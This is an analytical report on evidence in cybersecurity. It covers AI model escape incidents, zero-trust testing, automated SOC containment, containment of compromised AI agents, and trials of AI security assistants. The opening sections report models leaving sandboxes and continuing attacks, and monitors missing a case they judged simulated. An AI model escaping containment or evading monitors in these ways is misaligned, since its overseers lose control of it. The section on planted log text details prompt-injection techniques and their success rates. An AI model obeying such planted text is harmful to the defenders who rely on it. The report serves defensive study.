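Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. That is probably true, since the models left through an open path. But sealing does not always work, as OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. In *Episode II*, a post for the security vendor Securonix, Beardslee describes how the intrusion at Hugging Face then spread from a machine that processed datasets to cloud credentials and on to internal clusters.

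An incident report records what an intruder did given the controls in place. With one more control, the intruder would have acted differently, but the report can't show how. According to Anthropic, Cathedral failed against one set of systems and moved on to another. If the sales software had been secure, the agents might have given up, or they might have found a third way in after a week.

Luck also affects how incidents end. The internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic restarted that run from various points, the model kept attacking in most of the new runs. Its judgement was therefore less reliable as a safeguard than the original run suggested. Most incidents can't be rerun, so it is hard to tell from a report whether a good outcome came from a reliable safeguard or from luck.

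Unlike most victims, Anthropic had complete transcripts and could test its monitoring software on them. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and a filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding tool would have blocked two of them. Some newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Google's Beyond Zero could have the same problem because its engine reads agents' plans.

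Even these replays show only whether a monitor would have raised an alarm at a given moment in a recorded run, not what the model would have tried after it was blocked.

Public incidents are also a skewed sample. Companies may have to disclose breaches, but an attack that fails at the first check usually leaves only a log entry. Published incidents therefore include many cases where controls were missing and few where they worked.

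### Breaches aimed at AI systems

IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the 602 breached organisations in its latest survey had suffered a breach aimed at AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. The two most common causes were compromised APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI systems. Each accounted for 27% of these cases, or only about 33 organisations. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed the survey.

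The causes resemble those in Anthropic's two cases, an outside application in one and a misconfigured environment in the other. They suggest that an organisation with a limited budget should first check what is connected to its models, which account each connection uses and where data can go from there. Switching models is unlikely to help much, since IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports similar rates of incidents for open-source models and those from outside vendors.

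Attacks on the model itself still matter because they cost the most. Average losses were $6.07 million for model inversion, which recovers training data, and $5.89 million for prompt injection. The survey may also undercount these attacks, because it relies on what victims noticed. An organisation can easily confirm a cloud misconfiguration afterwards, but it may never learn that someone poisoned its training data or copied its weights.

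IBM's most quoted finding is that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper AI access controls. The number means little without knowing how many organisations lack such controls anyway. IBM gives a figure for that too, since only 40% of the organisations surveyed said they used access controls on AI models and data. Here is a rough comparison, taking the share with an AI breach as exactly 20%:

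| | All surveyed | Had an AI breach | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With AI access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| Without them | 361 | 110 | 30% |

AI breaches look about seven times as common among organisations without the controls, but the true effect is probably a good deal smaller. The 92% counts organisations that lacked *proper* controls, and after an AI breach, people are likely to decide that theirs were not proper. An organisation with the same controls and no AI breach would count itself among the 40%. Organisations that restrict access to their AI are probably also more careful in other ways. All 602 organisations had suffered some kind of breach, so the sample excludes any that their controls protected completely.

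An access check also can't protect a system that the security team doesn't know about. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports from the same survey that only 38% of organisations required IT approval before deploying AI, down from 45% the year before. Fewer than half were actively securing the identities of programs and agents, according to IBM.

### The Navy's Flank Speed

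The US Defense Department has tested zero trust more thoroughly than most organisations, though mostly on office systems and military networks without AI models. Its 2022 strategy lists 152 activities, 91 of which make up the "target" level that the whole department is meant to reach by the 2027 fiscal year. The other 61 make up the "advanced" level.

Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud version of Microsoft 365, was the first to meet the Defense Department's zero-trust targets. According to MeriTalk, it completed all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones while serving more than 560,000 users. The department's zero-trust office sponsored the tests, which began in the summer of 2023, and a second round confirmed the result in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Platforms Achieves Zero Trust Compliance Goals* quotes Randy Resnick, the department's chief zero trust officer, as saying that the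 defences "work very effectively".

These were purple-team tests, in which attackers and defenders work together, rather than red-team tests, in which the attackers try to win. The 16th Air Force says that in its own purple-team assessments, the two sides stay in constant contact, fix the problems they find and immediately run the test again. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but a perfect score at the end shows that the defenders fixed what the testers found, not how far an unannounced attacker would get.

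Microsoft (2025) writes that the testing took place "in close partnership" with the supplier. This probably sped up the repairs, and it also means that the supplier helped test its own product.

Flank Speed was also an easier case than most because the Navy built it as a new environment instead of adapting an old one. PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible, says this let it design zero trust into every part from the start. According to GovCIO Media, the Navy had already moved some users to an earlier cloud system and abandoned it because of its limitations. A company with 20 years of old servers and permissions can't easily start over in this way.

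### The Pentagon's red teams

Stronger evidence comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that doesn't run the systems it examines. Congress directs DOT&E to fund red teams that imitate real adversaries during major military exercises. Their attacks show whether a unit can still carry out its mission, which matters more than how many activities it has marked complete.

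DOT&E reports that red teams have difficulty degrading critical missions when well-trained people actively defend a network that uses zero-trust concepts. Its assessments for the 2022 fiscal year suggest that even a partial implementation of zero trust could help if experienced defenders support it.

Both findings concern zero trust combined with skilled defenders, so they don't show how much each contributes. To separate the two effects, the office would have to compare similar networks with and without zero trust, each with strong and weak defenders. Units with the best staff may also adopt zero trust first, in which case part of the apparent benefit comes from the staff. The findings are still useful to a buyer because they give no reason to think zero trust can replace a good security team.

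The attackers in these tests are weaker than the ones the Pentagon worries about most. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, warned that red teams "do not have the resources or personnel needed" to routinely imitate sophisticated near-peer attacks (Breaking Defense, 2022). In 2019 it had warned that tests without a realistic adversary may give network owners false confidence. This gap matters for an AI company because RAND's two highest security levels are meant to stop the best-resourced states.

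Evidence from commercial clouds is also weak. The office's 2024 report lists testing in them as a challenge, and Flank Speed and many AI systems run in them. Inside Defense reported a plan for National Security Agency hackers to attack cloud vendors' zero-trust offerings, which would be a harder test than a purple-team exercise. Edwards (2024), in *DOD's Annual Weapon Test Report Details Findings on Digital Modernization Efforts*, reports that the same office found many of the department's digital modernisation programmes had no test strategy.

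### Working examples, vendors' tests and coverage

NIST has shown that organisations can build zero trust systems from products on the market. Its practice guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 1800-35, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST built with 24 technology companies, which contributed their products. The project's engineers checked that each system granted and refused access as its policy required. These checks showed that different vendors' products can work together, but they did not test whether the systems could resist a determined attacker.

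Illumio, which sells segmentation software, hired the security firm Bishop Fox to simulate ransomware attacks in 2022. Segmentation combined with detection software stopped the attack in about ten minutes, nearly four times as fast as detection software alone. Segmentation plausibly helped, because malicious software spreads more slowly when most connections are closed. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Illumio paid for the comparison and a test network has few of the old connections that a real company has to leave open to keep working.

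How much of an organisation zero trust covers may matter as much as how well it works there. Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, surveyed 303 security leaders in late 2023. It found that 63% of organisations had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy, but that the strategy typically covered half of an organisation's environment or less. A competent intruder will spend more time on the less defended half, so an organisation can't assume that covering half its environment halves its risk.

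## How automated detection and containment work

The security operations center (SOC) has to find and stop intruders that access checks miss, and software now does much of this work.

### One intrusion, from log to block

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) simulates an attack on a small company network, with AI agents as the defenders. The attacker, modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group, scans the network, moves between machines, sets up a channel for sending commands to them and copies files out.

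Detection starts with logs of programs, logins and network connections, which machines send to a central store. In most companies, this store is a SIEM (security information and event management system). Other software checks the logs against rules, and in one run a rule flagged a web server as suspicious. A statistical model trained on the server's usual traffic might have raised the same alert when that traffic changed.

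In a real SOC, that alert would arrive among thousands of others. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Software therefore filters out alerts that are probably harmless, ranks the rest and groups related ones into incidents. Grouping helps because the steps of an attack often look ordinary separately. Phishing emails, unusual logins and large uploads happen every day, but all three on one account within an hour suggest an intrusion. Filtering is riskier because nobody may look at a real alert that the filter removes. Production systems typically aim to lose fewer than 2% of real alerts.

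The next step is investigation. In the simulation, an AI agent searched the logs and found that the web server had two kinds of connection to the same outside address. One was normal monitoring traffic. The other came from a program that used a different port and contacted the address at regular intervals, as malware often does to check for new commands. A rule based only on the address would have either blocked the monitoring or missed the malware.

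The agent could not change the network directly. It submitted a report in a fixed format, and ordinary code checked the requested action against a list of permitted ones, then blocked the malicious connection. A simpler system would run a playbook, a prepared sequence of steps such as blocking the address, disabling the account and notifying the analyst on duty.

The agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials, with one machine infected and no files stolen. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files. In four of these failures, the model wrote an analysis but left out the required report, so the code did not act. In the fifth, the agent concluded that it had not confirmed any malware. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its trials, and GPT-4o mini did so in two of six.

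In the successful trials, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent's first prompt. This timing starts after the alert, so it excludes any time the attacker spent unnoticed. Every trial included an attack, so the trials can't measure how often the agents would block legitimate traffic.

### Four kinds of automation

Studies often put very different tools together as "AI and automation". Here is what each kind might do about the web server:

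| Kind | What it does | Who decides on the block | A typical mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-rule automation | Blocks any connection that matches a written rule | An engineer, in advance | Misses an attack that no rule describes |
| Machine-learning detection | Raises an alert because the server's traffic has changed | Nobody yet | Flags a new but harmless program |
| Assistant | Summarises the logs and suggests a block | An analyst | Gives a wrong summary that the analyst trusts |
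| Agent that acts alone | Investigates and orders the block | The agent, within set limits | Blocks the wrong thing |

The difference matters because these tools shorten different parts of a breach. Better detection reduces dwell time, an assistant mostly reduces time to resolution, and playbooks and autonomous agents can reduce time to contain. If companies with "AI and automation" contain breaches faster, the cause could be an old account-disabling script rather than AI.

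Playbooks have acted without a human for years. An agent adds judgement about cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical work, but vendors are already selling products that make them. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product that contains "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself.

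### Ways to contain an intruder

The usual containment actions are to isolate a machine, revoke an account's sessions and credentials, block traffic to an address, and suspend an AI agent.

Isolation normally relies on security software on the suspect machine, which an intruder may have disabled. But when Microsoft Defender identifies a device as under an attacker's control, every other device enrolled in Defender stops communicating with it, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*. This works even if the suspect device has no security software, though the device can still reach anything that isn't enrolled.

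An account needs different treatment, because an intruder with a stolen password can move to another machine. Resetting the password may not be enough if the intruder is already logged in, so the SOC must also end existing sessions. The security blogger Appel explains that devices enrolled in Defender can refuse a contained user's network logins and end that user's remote desktop sessions while other legitimate traffic continues.

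Zero trust can make containment much quicker. In an older network, an administrator may have to disable an account separately in the remote-access service, the file servers and a dozen applications. With zero trust, the SOC changes the account's status at the policy decision point, and every enforcement point refuses the account's next request. The SOC doesn't first have to work out which system the intruder is in. Beyond Zero, by Valente and Zalewski, links containment to access policy in this way.

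The change takes effect almost immediately in a system that checks every request, as BeyondCorp does. If a service accepts a 30-minute token without checking back, an intruder may keep access for up to 30 minutes. Old systems that don't use the decision point must be handled separately.

Other automation can undo a containment. Microsoft warns that some companies run a script that regularly makes sure all current employees have working accounts. Such a script could re-enable a disabled account in the middle of an attack.

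### Containing a model or an agent

Some attacks on AI systems give the SOC little to detect. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an attacker persuades a customer-service chatbot to reveal another user's data. In network traffic, this looks like an ordinary request with a successful response. There may be no malware, no stolen password and no machine to isolate.

Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues in an abstract for a NIST event that defenders have to contain agents by limiting what the agents are authorised to do, rather than by isolating network segments. In the renewal example, cutting the assistant agent off from part of the network would achieve little if it could still send email. The SOC should revoke the agent's credentials and any it has delegated to other agents.

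Suspending the agent is often not enough. Many agents keep a memory between tasks, and an attacker may have planted an instruction there that takes effect when the agent restarts. The SOC therefore has to clear the memory or restore a copy from before the attack. It also has to replace any passwords the agent could see and remove any poisoned documents from the retrieval store so the agent can't read them again. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, includes sample playbooks for injected memories, poisoned retrieval stores, poisoned training data and prompt injection.

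If the model itself is compromised, the organisation can restore an earlier version, provided it kept one and knows when the tampering happened. The fix is only temporary if the poisoned data stays in the training set, and rolling back can't help if the weights were stolen.

These steps can disrupt a lot of legitimate work. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in another of the NIST abstracts, describes a choice between killing an agent in the middle of a job, rolling back a model and isolating a knowledge base that other systems depend on. An agent stopped halfway through a payment run may leave some suppliers paid and others not. Saul recommends preparing playbooks and including machine-learning engineers in exercises, since they know the models' history but may never have taken part in an incident response.

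An agent can also do some detection and containment itself. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives an agent plain-language rules for identifying and repairing incidents. For example, after the agent runs code, it checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans. Across three types of agent, AIR detected more than 90% of incidents, and over 95% of repairs succeeded.

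The weakness is that the agent that caused the incident also has to recognise it. An agent may do this well when it has made an ordinary mistake, but a prompt injection that causes it to copy a file could also cause it to judge the copy harmless. Revoking the agent's credentials from outside does not depend on its cooperation.

### When to act without a human

An automated system that has found a probable intruder can contain it now or wait for an analyst. The better choice is the one with the lower expected loss. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, L the extra loss from waiting if it is, and C the loss from containing something harmless.

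- Waiting costs L if the alert is real, so its expected cost is pL.
- Containing costs C if the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C.

The system should act when waiting costs more:

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the system should act when

p > C / (C + L)

The following two cases use invented costs. Waiting causes the same loss in both, but wrongly isolating a laptop inconveniences one employee, while wrongly isolating a login server stops the whole company from working.

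| | Laptop | Central login server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a wrongful containment, C | $2,000 | $400,000 |
| Loss from waiting, L | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Threshold, C / (C + L) | about 4% | about 89% |
| If p is 20%: expected cost of waiting | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| If p is 20%: expected cost of containing | $1,600 | $320,000 |

When the chance of a real attack is 20%, the system should isolate a laptop immediately but ask a person before isolating a server. A company that uses one threshold for everything will isolate laptops too slowly or servers too quickly.

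Even 4% is hard to reach because real attacks are rare. Suppose 0.01% of alerts are real, and a classifier passes 99% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. Out of a million alerts, it will pass 99 real and 9,999 false ones, so p is only about 1%. A second check that is equally accurate and independent of the first would raise p to about 50%, enough for the laptop. The server would need a third such check, which would raise p to about 99%.

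This is a good reason to combine evidence from different sources. Microsoft draws on signals from accounts, devices, email and online applications before its attack disruption feature acts. But two alerts based on the same log entry are not independent, and treating them as independent makes p look much higher than it is. *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024), a slide deck, advertises "99%+ confidence". That would be enough for either machine if it means that at least 99 of every 100 containments are correct. A buyer should ask what share of containments are correct, since a model's confidence score may not be a probability.

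L covers only the part of the breach's damage that comes from waiting, so it depends on how fast people respond. It's small at noon, when an analyst can answer in two minutes, and much larger at 3am on a Sunday. It also grows when attackers move faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out new Security Operations agents* (2026) cites a Google report in which the time between a break-in and the handover of access to a second group of attackers fell from eight hours to 22 seconds in three years. A brief wait for more evidence may still be worthwhile, since Google says its triage agent takes 60 seconds to do an analysis that typically takes a person 30 minutes.

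The server's L is probably too low in this example, because an intruder who controls logins can get into almost everything. Raising it to $2 million lowers the threshold to about 17%. The formula also assumes that containment prevents all the loss from waiting and that the analyst would reach the right answer. If containment prevents only half the loss, the laptop's threshold rises to about 7%.

A low threshold also means a lot of mistakes. At 5%, 19 out of 20 isolated laptops are harmless. Under the formula, isolating them is still the better choice, but the formula counts each mistake separately. If a company wrongly isolates 95 laptops in a day, the mistakes will overwhelm the help desk and employees will look for ways around the security software, so each mistake will cost more than $2,000.

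### Broad privileges

Software that can contain any account needs power over all of them, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. To disable accounts, Microsoft's identity product by default acts as the most privileged local account on the domain controller, the server that manages logins in many company networks. An attacker who took over that software could probably take over the network too.

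One safeguard is to give the AI a short list of actions instead of a command line. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model chooses one of six actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a program or disabling a user, and supplies only the target. Ordinary code checks that the target has the right form, inserts it into a prepared command and checks the result.

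The researchers tested this with 54 artificial alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions in response. A person had to approve each action, and the researchers carried none out. In a password-guessing attack, all 36 proposals were correct and would have blocked the attacker's address. In another attack, the model proposed stopping a program but named the wrong target, and the checks would have rejected that proposal.

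The third attack used a stolen account. The model should have disabled the account, but four times it proposed blocking the attacker's address instead, which an intruder could have evaded by logging in again from another address. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a success for their design because the action was on the safe list. A short list prevents dangerous commands, but the model can still pick the wrong action from it.

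### Planted text in the logs

Attackers write part of the logs that defensive AI reads. A web server records the address a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and a login system records the username someone typed. Any of these can contain a prompt injection. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues built an automated attack of this kind on agents that manage IT systems. The attack requires no prior knowledge of the target. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the false log entries led the agents to compromise their own systems.

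In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well such text can hide an attack. They added it to artificial logs of malicious activity and asked GPT-4o mini to classify the events, summarise them or recommend a response. On average, the added text worked 26.6% of the time with no defences and 11.8% with the strongest set of defences.

Simply telling the model to ignore previous instructions never worked in the classification test. A fake note from a SOC administrator saying the entry was approved worked 68% of the time. This fell to 15% when the prompt marked the log fields as untrusted data, but was 33% when the researchers also limited the model to a fixed set of answers. Summaries were the most vulnerable. A false end-of-log marker followed by a verdict of harmless corrupted 96% of them without defences and 38% with fixed answers. The tests used GPT-4o mini, a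 small, old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the weakness in summaries is worth testing for because analysts may read only the summary.

In the test by Koutidis and colleagues, screening logs with a second model raised the share of planted texts caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless line in a thousand. It also raised the median delay from 0.3 to 14 seconds. The planted texts came from general collections of harmful requests, so text written specifically to mislead a security analyst might evade the screen more often. Because the main model doesn't receive blocked entries, an attacker could also add an obvious injection on purpose to keep the rest of an entry from being analysed, so a person should review whatever the screen blocks.

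A more reliable approach is to track who wrote each field. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating what the cloud provider recorded, such as the time, from what the visitor supplied. Software would shorten the visitor's text and mark it as data before the model reads it, and would use only the provider's fields to link events. The paper's prototype applies this separation only when linking events. Pasquini and colleagues also use the regular structure of logs to remove planted text, and report that this defence reliably blocked their attacks without affecting the agents' normal work.

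### Outages from wrongful containment

An automated response to a false alarm can take down a service just as an attack can. Koutidis and colleagues warn that in a factory or power station, a mistaken response could create a safety problem by disconnecting a sensor or stopping a controller, although they don't give a real example. An attacker might also cause an outage deliberately by faking signs of an intrusion on the login server so that the defender's software shuts it down.

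Companies can exclude critical machines from automatic action. Microsoft allows this for groups of devices but advises excluding only a few, because an intruder can hide more easily on an excluded machine. Even at the level called "semi", Microsoft Defender can contain a device without approval. Companies can also let automatic containment restrict only some of what a critical machine does. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes containment for such machines that depends on the device's role.

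Limiting how fast the software acts reduces the harm when it is wrong about many machines at once. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions per cycle and make the system wait before acting on the same target again. Analysts also need a fast way to reverse mistakes. In Defender, they can release a contained user or device from the incident page, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

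Containments can also expire unless an analyst renews them, a feature that Barbieri and colleagues say their own system still lacks. Suppose a four-hour outage of the login server accounts for the $400,000 cost. If the block ends after 30 minutes, a mistake costs about $50,000, and the threshold for acting without a human falls from 89% to 50%. The analyst then has half an hour to review the evidence before a real intruder gets back in.

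## Controlled experiments with security analysts

An AI assistant is useful in a SOC only if it helps analysts work faster or make better decisions. The most direct test is a randomised controlled trial, which gives the AI to a randomly chosen group of analysts and compares them with the rest. If the groups are large enough, they start out similar, so a difference in results probably comes from the AI. Comparing companies with and without the AI is less conclusive, because well-run companies may be quicker to buy it.

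### Microsoft's first trials of Security Copilot

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft's AI assistant on 149 security novices in October 2023 and on 147 professionals that winter. Everyone used a simulated Microsoft Defender console with traces of a ransomware attack and an email fraud, and half also had Copilot. All participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

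| | Novices | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score out of 15, without and with Copilot | 7.2 → 9.7 | 9.1 → 9.7 |
| Key facts in the summary, out of 15 | 5.9 → 10.6 | 4.7 → 7.0 |
| Estimated time saved at equal accuracy | 26% | 23% |

Novices gained far more accuracy from Copilot than professionals did, and novices who used it scored slightly higher than professionals who didn't. Those scores don't mean that novices with Copilot are ready to work as analysts. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the questions closely matched what Copilot does, whereas a working analyst also has to figure out which questions to ask.

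The professionals' gain came almost entirely from the questions about scripts. In the task closest to containment, choosing a response, Copilot made them no more accurate and 26% slower. Edelman and colleagues suggest that they were slower because the task was short and Copilot often took over 20 seconds to open.

The summaries are weaker evidence. A language model counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained but did not check for invented claims, and participants could paste in Copilot's own text. Novices also scored higher than professionals when neither group used AI, so the count may partly measure how much people wrote. Invented claims are a real risk. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) describe experiments with 18 analysts and 50 incidents. Banstola and colleagues report that in these experiments,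 summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong, while those that analysts wrote with AI took less effort and read better.

The time savings are also estimates. Edelman and colleagues estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy and compared that with the time the Copilot group took. This assumes that more time would have raised the control group's scores, which is doubtful for novices who can't read the script at all. In the raw data, novices without Copilot took only about 5 minutes longer, partly because many gave up. Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes, which suggests that analysts' own impressions of how much time a tool saves are poor evidence.

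Copilot has changed greatly since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Microsoft has since used the same method to study zero-trust policy. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) gave 162 identity administrators four tasks involving the rules that decide who may log in and under what conditions. Those with Microsoft's agent scored 48% higher overall and were an estimated 43% faster at equal accuracy, even though both groups could use web searches and other AI tools.

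The largest gain was in spotting which standard zero-trust policies were missing from a small simulated organisation. With the agent's help, the administrators' average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 0.46 is still too low to rely on. Most of the administrators had more than three years' experience, so the low scores suggest that real organisations may have unnoticed gaps in their policies. The trial did not measure how often administrators accepted bad suggestions from the agent.

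### The Cloud Security Alliance and Dropzone AI

In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with experience in security operations centers or incident response to investigate alerts with or without an agent from Dropzone AI. The group without the agent used two ordinary monitoring products, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. Everyone investigated one alert about access to a cloud storage folder and another about failed logins.

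In Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, the storage alert took an average of 58 minutes with the agent and 105 without it, a 45% reduction. The login alert took an average of 30 minutes with the agent and 78 without it, a 61% reduction.

Published accounts disagree about accuracy, which here means the share of people who correctly judged whether an alert needed further action.

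| Account | Storage alert, with and without AI | Login alert, with and without AI | Gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) | 97% and 68% | 85% and 63% | 29 and 22 points |
| Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) | 97% and 86% | 85% and 81% | 11 and 4 points |

The alliance's figures are more likely to be right. The summary of the full report, Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), gives an improvement of "22–29%", which matches the first row but not the second. The range must be in percentage points, because the relative improvements are 43% (from 68% to 97%) and 35% (from 63% to 85%). Dropzone AI writes that analysts were 22–29% "more likely" to reach the correct conclusion, which understates the relative improvement. The alliance's press release also swaps the two scenarios,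 giving 22% for the storage alert and 29% for the login alert.

Even the larger gaps are based on one yes-or-no judgement about each of two alerts. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the unaided group did only moderately better than chance. If both alerts did need action, a tool that labelled every alert an attack would have scored 100%. The study can't show how well the agent would handle the harmless alerts that take up most of an analyst's day.

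The alliance also concludes that AI makes analysts more resistant to fatigue. It scored the completeness of each investigation against seven expected steps. Between the first alert and the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group. But accuracy fell more with AI, by 12 points compared with 5 without it. The two alerts were also about different things, so completeness may have fallen partly because the second alert was harder to document, not just because analysts were tired.

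Dropzone says it commissioned the study. The alliance says its own analysts interpreted the data and Dropzone had no influence on the content. The design of the comparison still favoured Dropzone, because the other group had no automated assistance. A company whose analysts already use a general chatbot should expect a smaller gain.

Virtualization Review reports that both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. These ratings are weak evidence that the AI group did not rely on the AI too much, which is how the article interprets them. The manual group was just as confident while getting about a third of its answers wrong, so confidence had little to do with accuracy. To test for overreliance, researchers have to observe what people do when the AI makes a mistake.

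### An agent that sorts suspicious emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of a Microsoft agent that reads suspicious emails reported by employees and decides whether each one is malicious. Employees of a large company may report hundreds or thousands of these emails a week, and most turn out to be harmless. The trial randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to classify.

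| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Those the agent flagged came first | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent flagged came first | Its verdict, its reasons and its usual accuracy |

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had classified every one correctly. Bono therefore changed some verdicts to create mistakes for the analysts to catch. For a "synthetic false negative", Bono changed a malicious email's verdict to harmless and attached a plausible explanation that the agent had written for a harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a real one. For a synthetic false positive, Bono changed a harmless email's verdict to malicious.

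Each set of 25 emails contained five malicious ones, of which the agent had flagged four and "cleared" one, and 20 harmless ones, of which it had cleared 19 and "flagged" one. The agent therefore appeared to have a recall of 80% (it flagged four of the five malicious emails) and a precision of 80% (four of the five emails it flagged were malicious). These figures are close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. The Aware group was correctly told that malicious verdicts were right 80% of the time and harmless verdicts 95%.

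In the product, analysts never see the emails that the agent clears, an arrangement Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. The analysts in the trial read every email, and Bono then calculated the results they would have had under this protocol by combining their decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's decisions on the rest. This calculation produced the headline result that analysts with the agent find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

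| Gain in malicious emails found per minute | 12% of emails are malicious | 20% are malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent makes no mistakes | 6.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Agent has 80% precision and recall | 5.0 times | 3.1 times |

Bono calls the bottom right-hand figure pessimistic, but the 80% is Microsoft's own estimate of the agent's accuracy. The best guess for a company like Microsoft is therefore 5.0. The agent's perfect record on the sample is weak evidence that it does better, since an agent with 80% recall would catch all 11 malicious emails about one time in twelve.

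To see where such a large gain comes from, take the number of malicious emails an analyst finds per minute:

finds per minute = (share of emails read that are malicious × share of those the analyst recognises) / minutes per email

A perfect agent with the resolve-benign protocol raises the malicious share of the emails an analyst reads from 12% to 100%, which by itself multiplies the result by about 8.5. Analysts then spend longer on each email, which reduces the gain to a factor of 6.5. Applying the same calculation to the Blind group, Bono estimates that 83% of the gain comes from removing the cleared emails and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

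Almost all of the gain disappears if analysts have to read everything. The Aware group, which did so, took 50.5 minutes against the control group's 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups found about four of the five malicious emails. But the agent did help the Aware group avoid false alarms, as its analysts wrongly flagged about three harmless emails each, compared with about seven in the control group.

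### Malicious emails that the agent cleared

Every analyst saw one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared. In the Aware group, 46% (about 26 of 56) missed it, compared with 17% (about 9 of 52) in the control group. The abstract omits this result. Its statement that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts" is about the opposite mistake, accepting a malicious verdict on a harmless email.

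The evidence for that claim is also thin. When the agent flagged a harmless email, 54% of the Aware group agreed with it, while 48% of the control group made the same mistake unprompted. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the Aware group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 percentage points lower than the control group's to 24 points higher.

Bono argues that the 46% supports the resolve-benign protocol. If analysts mostly agree with the agent when it clears an email, having them read those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. It would be better to let the agent close the emails it clears and have analysts concentrate on the flagged ones, where they seem to think for themselves.

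The obvious objection is that nobody then catches the agent's misses. The Aware group missed 46% of these emails, but under the protocol the company misses 100% of them. Here is how the three ways of working compare for 25 emails when the agent has 80% precision and recall, calculated from the trial's averages:

| | Malicious emails found, out of 5 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged, out of 20 | Analyst's time |
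| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst alone | About 4 | 7 | 57 minutes |
| Analyst reads everything and sees the verdicts | About 4 | 3 | 50 minutes |
| Agent closes what it clears | 3.5 | 0.5 | About 16 minutes |

Bono writes that the agent's productivity gains "imply no protection costs", because the difference in recall was not statistically significant. But a trial this small can fail to detect a real loss. Recall was 70% under the protocol and 79% in the control group. After adjusting for experience, the gap was 4 points, outside the 3-point band Bono gives as an example of an acceptable change. The protocol's recall is the agent's recall multiplied by the share of flagged emails that analysts confirm, here 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70. At that confirmation rate, the agent would need a recall of about 90% to match the control group's 79%.

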